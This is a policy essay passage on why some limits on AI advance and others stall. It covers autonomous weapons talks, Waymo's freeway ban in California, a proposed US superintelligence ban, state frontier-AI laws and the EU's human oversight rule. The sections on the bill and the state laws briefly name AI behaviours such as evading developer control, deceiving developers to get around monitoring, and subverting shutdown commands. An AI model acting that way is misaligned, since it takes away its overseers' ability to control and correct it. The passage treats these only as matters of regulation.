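Military interest explains the record of the UN talks better than public opinion does. Majorities in Russia, the United States and Israel opposed autonomous weapons in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, yet all three governments resist negotiations on a treaty. In India, the other opponent that Lex International named, the public favoured the weapons, so opinion and military interest point the same way. The American vote in 2025 followed a change of government, with no sign of a matching change in public opinion. Many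 of the states that support a treaty have little prospect of leading in this technology, so they would give up little by accepting a ban and might gain protection from it.

These comparisons are rough, because a person can oppose the weapons while doubting that rivals would keep an agreement. Public opinion may also have influenced governments in less visible ways. The Pentagon's assurance that it did not want weapons without human involvement suggests that its officials expected the public to dislike the idea. A government can respond to opinion by keeping a weapon but describing it differently, for instance by stressing that a commander chose the area.

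Public opinion would probably have more influence if more people based their votes on the issue, but so few American voters treat AI as a priority that a party can disappoint the rest and lose few votes.

The landmine treaty shows how much a well-established ban can depend on whether its members feel secure. The campaign for it won over most of the world's governments and became a model for the campaign against autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26, citing the threat from Russia. Most members stayed, so the withdrawals do not show that the ban was useless. But these five democracies had accepted the moral case against landmines and set it aside when they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

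## Which limits on civilian AI have advanced

Fear of a rogue machine has influenced the rules for civilian AI more than it has influenced the proposals on weapons. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering AI that evades human control. These laws require companies to assess the danger and report incidents, but they don't stop anyone from building a more capable system. The bill in Congress that would stop them has not passed. An ordinary failure led to one of the firmest limits of 2026, when California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways after they drove into roadworks.

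### Waymo and the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas that had them, although the order applied only in California.

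In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, department spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the department made the decision because the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and by November the department was dealing with a fault the company had already tried to fix.

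The DMV treated driving around the police as a failure of perception, though it may look like disobedience. Before freeway rides can resume, the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

According to Waymo, there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

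The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was lower by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries. The institute's rate for Waymo is nearly twice the company's, so it probably counted minor crashes too.

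Waymo's good average is weak evidence about freeway safety, because its estimate for human drivers leaves freeways out. A car can be much safer than a person at city junctions and still endanger a road crew. The restriction is therefore not a clear case of a few visible failures outweighing a good average. The department restricted the cars only in the setting where they had failed. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. In April it had approved rules that strengthened oversight and opened the state to larger autonomous vehicles for freight and transit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

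The visible failures still mattered, since the department acted before anyone was hurt. Cars that run the same software are likely to share its faults, so three work-zone incursions are stronger evidence about the rest of Waymo's fleet than three careless people are about other drivers. The department would not close the freeways to all human drivers if three of them entered a work zone. By the same reasoning, a government would have grounds to withdraw every copy of an autonomous weapon after one strike on a bus, even if the weapon's average record was better than that of human pilots.

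### A bill against machines that nobody can control

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill aimed directly at the fear of rogue AI. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise what it would do:

- Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.
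- The regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

The sponsors define superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions depend on what a system can do, so the ban would apply to a sufficiently capable model even if it always followed instructions.

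Sanders gave loss of control as his main reason for the bill, asking whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

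The sponsors had other reasons too. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, report that Sanders and Casar announced their plan after a string of cyberattacks that used AI, and that both had been warning about job losses. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Earlier in the year he had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and stand with workers who expect AI to enrich billionaires at their expense. So even the bill that most directly addresses the fear of a rogue machine was part of a wider campaign about jobs, security and corporate power.

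### What the three state laws cover

The three state laws apply to "frontier" models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, final text, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), take effect in January 2027. California and New York define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

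All three laws rely on a definition of "catastrophic risk". In California and New York, it means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
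- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last of these is almost exactly what campaigners and film-makers mean by a rogue machine. The Illinois definition also includes it. California's legislators gave the fullest explanation, citing concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions" that include hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's legislators mentioned only catastrophic risks in their findings, but adopted the same definition.

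The two states also define a "critical safety incident", which a company has to report.

| Concern | What counts as an incident in California and New York | Limit on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model | Someone must die or suffer bodily injury |
| Loss of control | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
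| Theft or tampering | An unauthorised person accesses, alters or takes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Someone must die or suffer bodily injury |
| Misuse or error | Harm results from a catastrophic risk | The harm must fit the definition above |

The table shows why few ordinary accidents fall under these laws. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice, a biased hiring program or a driverless car that hits a pedestrian would not normally count. Under the third row, the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. Deception is the only entry that does not require harm, so on this point the legislators were stricter about rogue behaviour than about theft.

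California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both states require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. They choose the thresholds and precautions themselves. Neither state requires an off switch, a maximum failure rate or permission before release.

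These duties only partly address the concern about accountability. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. But the act gives victims no new right to sue, and developers can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The incident reports are also exempt from public records laws in both states, although officials will publish anonymised summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

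Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to do so, though the audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither of the other two states requires an outsider to check whether a company does what it has promised.

These definitions do not address the dignity objection. All three laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from catastrophic risk. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to select targets, the resulting deaths would not count toward that risk, however many there were.

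### Human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the human decision that most people want. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and the courts, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override or disregard its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

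The rule's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which covers error and bias as well as unexpected system behavior. It partly satisfies a defendant who wants a person to hear the case. But a person who can override a risk score does not necessarily consider each one carefully, and about half of Americans oppose any role for AI in decisions such as parole. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so the rule does not cover autonomous weapons.

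The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that companies need to show they comply, including with the human oversight requirement, were not ready. The new dates would be as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

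### Why some limits pass and others stall

Governments have adopted requirements for reports, audits and human oversight, as well as bans on particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited several uses, including social scoring and predicting solely from a profile that a person will commit a crime. California's order against Waymo also bans one activity. Proposals for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, which would limit how capable a general AI system may become, have stalled.

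| Limit | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No driverless Waymo rides on California freeways | Error | In force |
| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Loss of control, theft, misuse, accountability | In force in California, due in New York and Illinois |
| Independent audits of large developers | Accountability for all of these risks | Law in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
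| Human oversight of high-risk systems in the EU | Error, bias and, in part, dignity | Law, with a delay proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Loss of control | A bill in Congress |

All three state laws address loss of control, so legislators are responding to rogue AI as well as to ordinary failures. They seem to accept the fear of losing control as a reason to collect information, but not yet as a reason to stop work. There are too few cases to tell clearly which of several possible explanations is right.

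The limits that have advanced are mostly those that cost industry little. Legislators in California and New York noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws mostly turned an existing practice into a duty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. In New York, legislators dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A ban on superintelligence would cost the leading developers far more than any of these measures, because it would forbid what several of them say they are trying to build.

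The Waymo order is a partial exception, since it took a service away from the company in five metropolitan areas. But the department could change the permit without a legislature's approval, and it was dealing with one company and a fault that the company could fix. No regulator in the United States has a comparable permit that it could withdraw from a frontier model developer.

It also helped that these laws were easy to draft, especially as they spread from state to state. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. After New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act, a compromise replaced much of its text with California's. Illinois legislators modelled their law on the other two. The laws also use thresholds that a company can check for itself, such as computing power and revenue.

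The ban's definition is much harder to apply. Whether a system matches people "across a broad range" of tasks depends on which tasks and people a court chooses, and a developer might not know until after training whether its system is covered. On a broad reading, some current models might already qualify. This is a serious defect in a law that could send people to prison, but legislators can amend the definition if they want the rule, and the pause in the same bill does not depend on defining superintelligence. Drafting problems are therefore more likely to slow the bill than to explain its lack of support.

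Lobbying is the explanation politicians offer most readily. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Pritzker is a Democrat accusing his opponents, and the industry's public position is more mixed. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight, while President Trump resisted it. Companies can publicly support reporting rules and still oppose a ban, so their statements don't show how they lobby. The changes to the RAISE Act are consistent with industry pressure, but they could equally reflect the New York governor's wish to match California's rules.

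Another explanation is that the successful rules serve several concerns at once. People worried about rogue AI, theft or unaccountable companies can all support a duty to report incidents without agreeing on which danger is greatest. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's AI safety law, speaks of transparency, accountability and public safety as well as catastrophe. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law in nearly the same terms. "Meaningful human control" has had a similar appeal in the debate on weapons.

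Addressing a broad range of concerns is not enough to get a limit passed, however. Sanders and Casar also appealed to people worried about jobs, cyberattacks and billionaires, and a pause would address almost any serious danger from advanced AI. The rules that passed were both broad and cheap for the companies, so it is hard to tell which quality explains their success. Illinois's audit requirement offers a partial test, because audits cost more than publishing a document and the requirement passed anyway. If other states copy it once the audits begin, cost will look less important.

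Time may also account for some of the difference. The proposed ban is less than three months old, whereas California needed two attempts to pass its law. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans, but Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Even if the new Congress passed the bill, President Trump could veto it.
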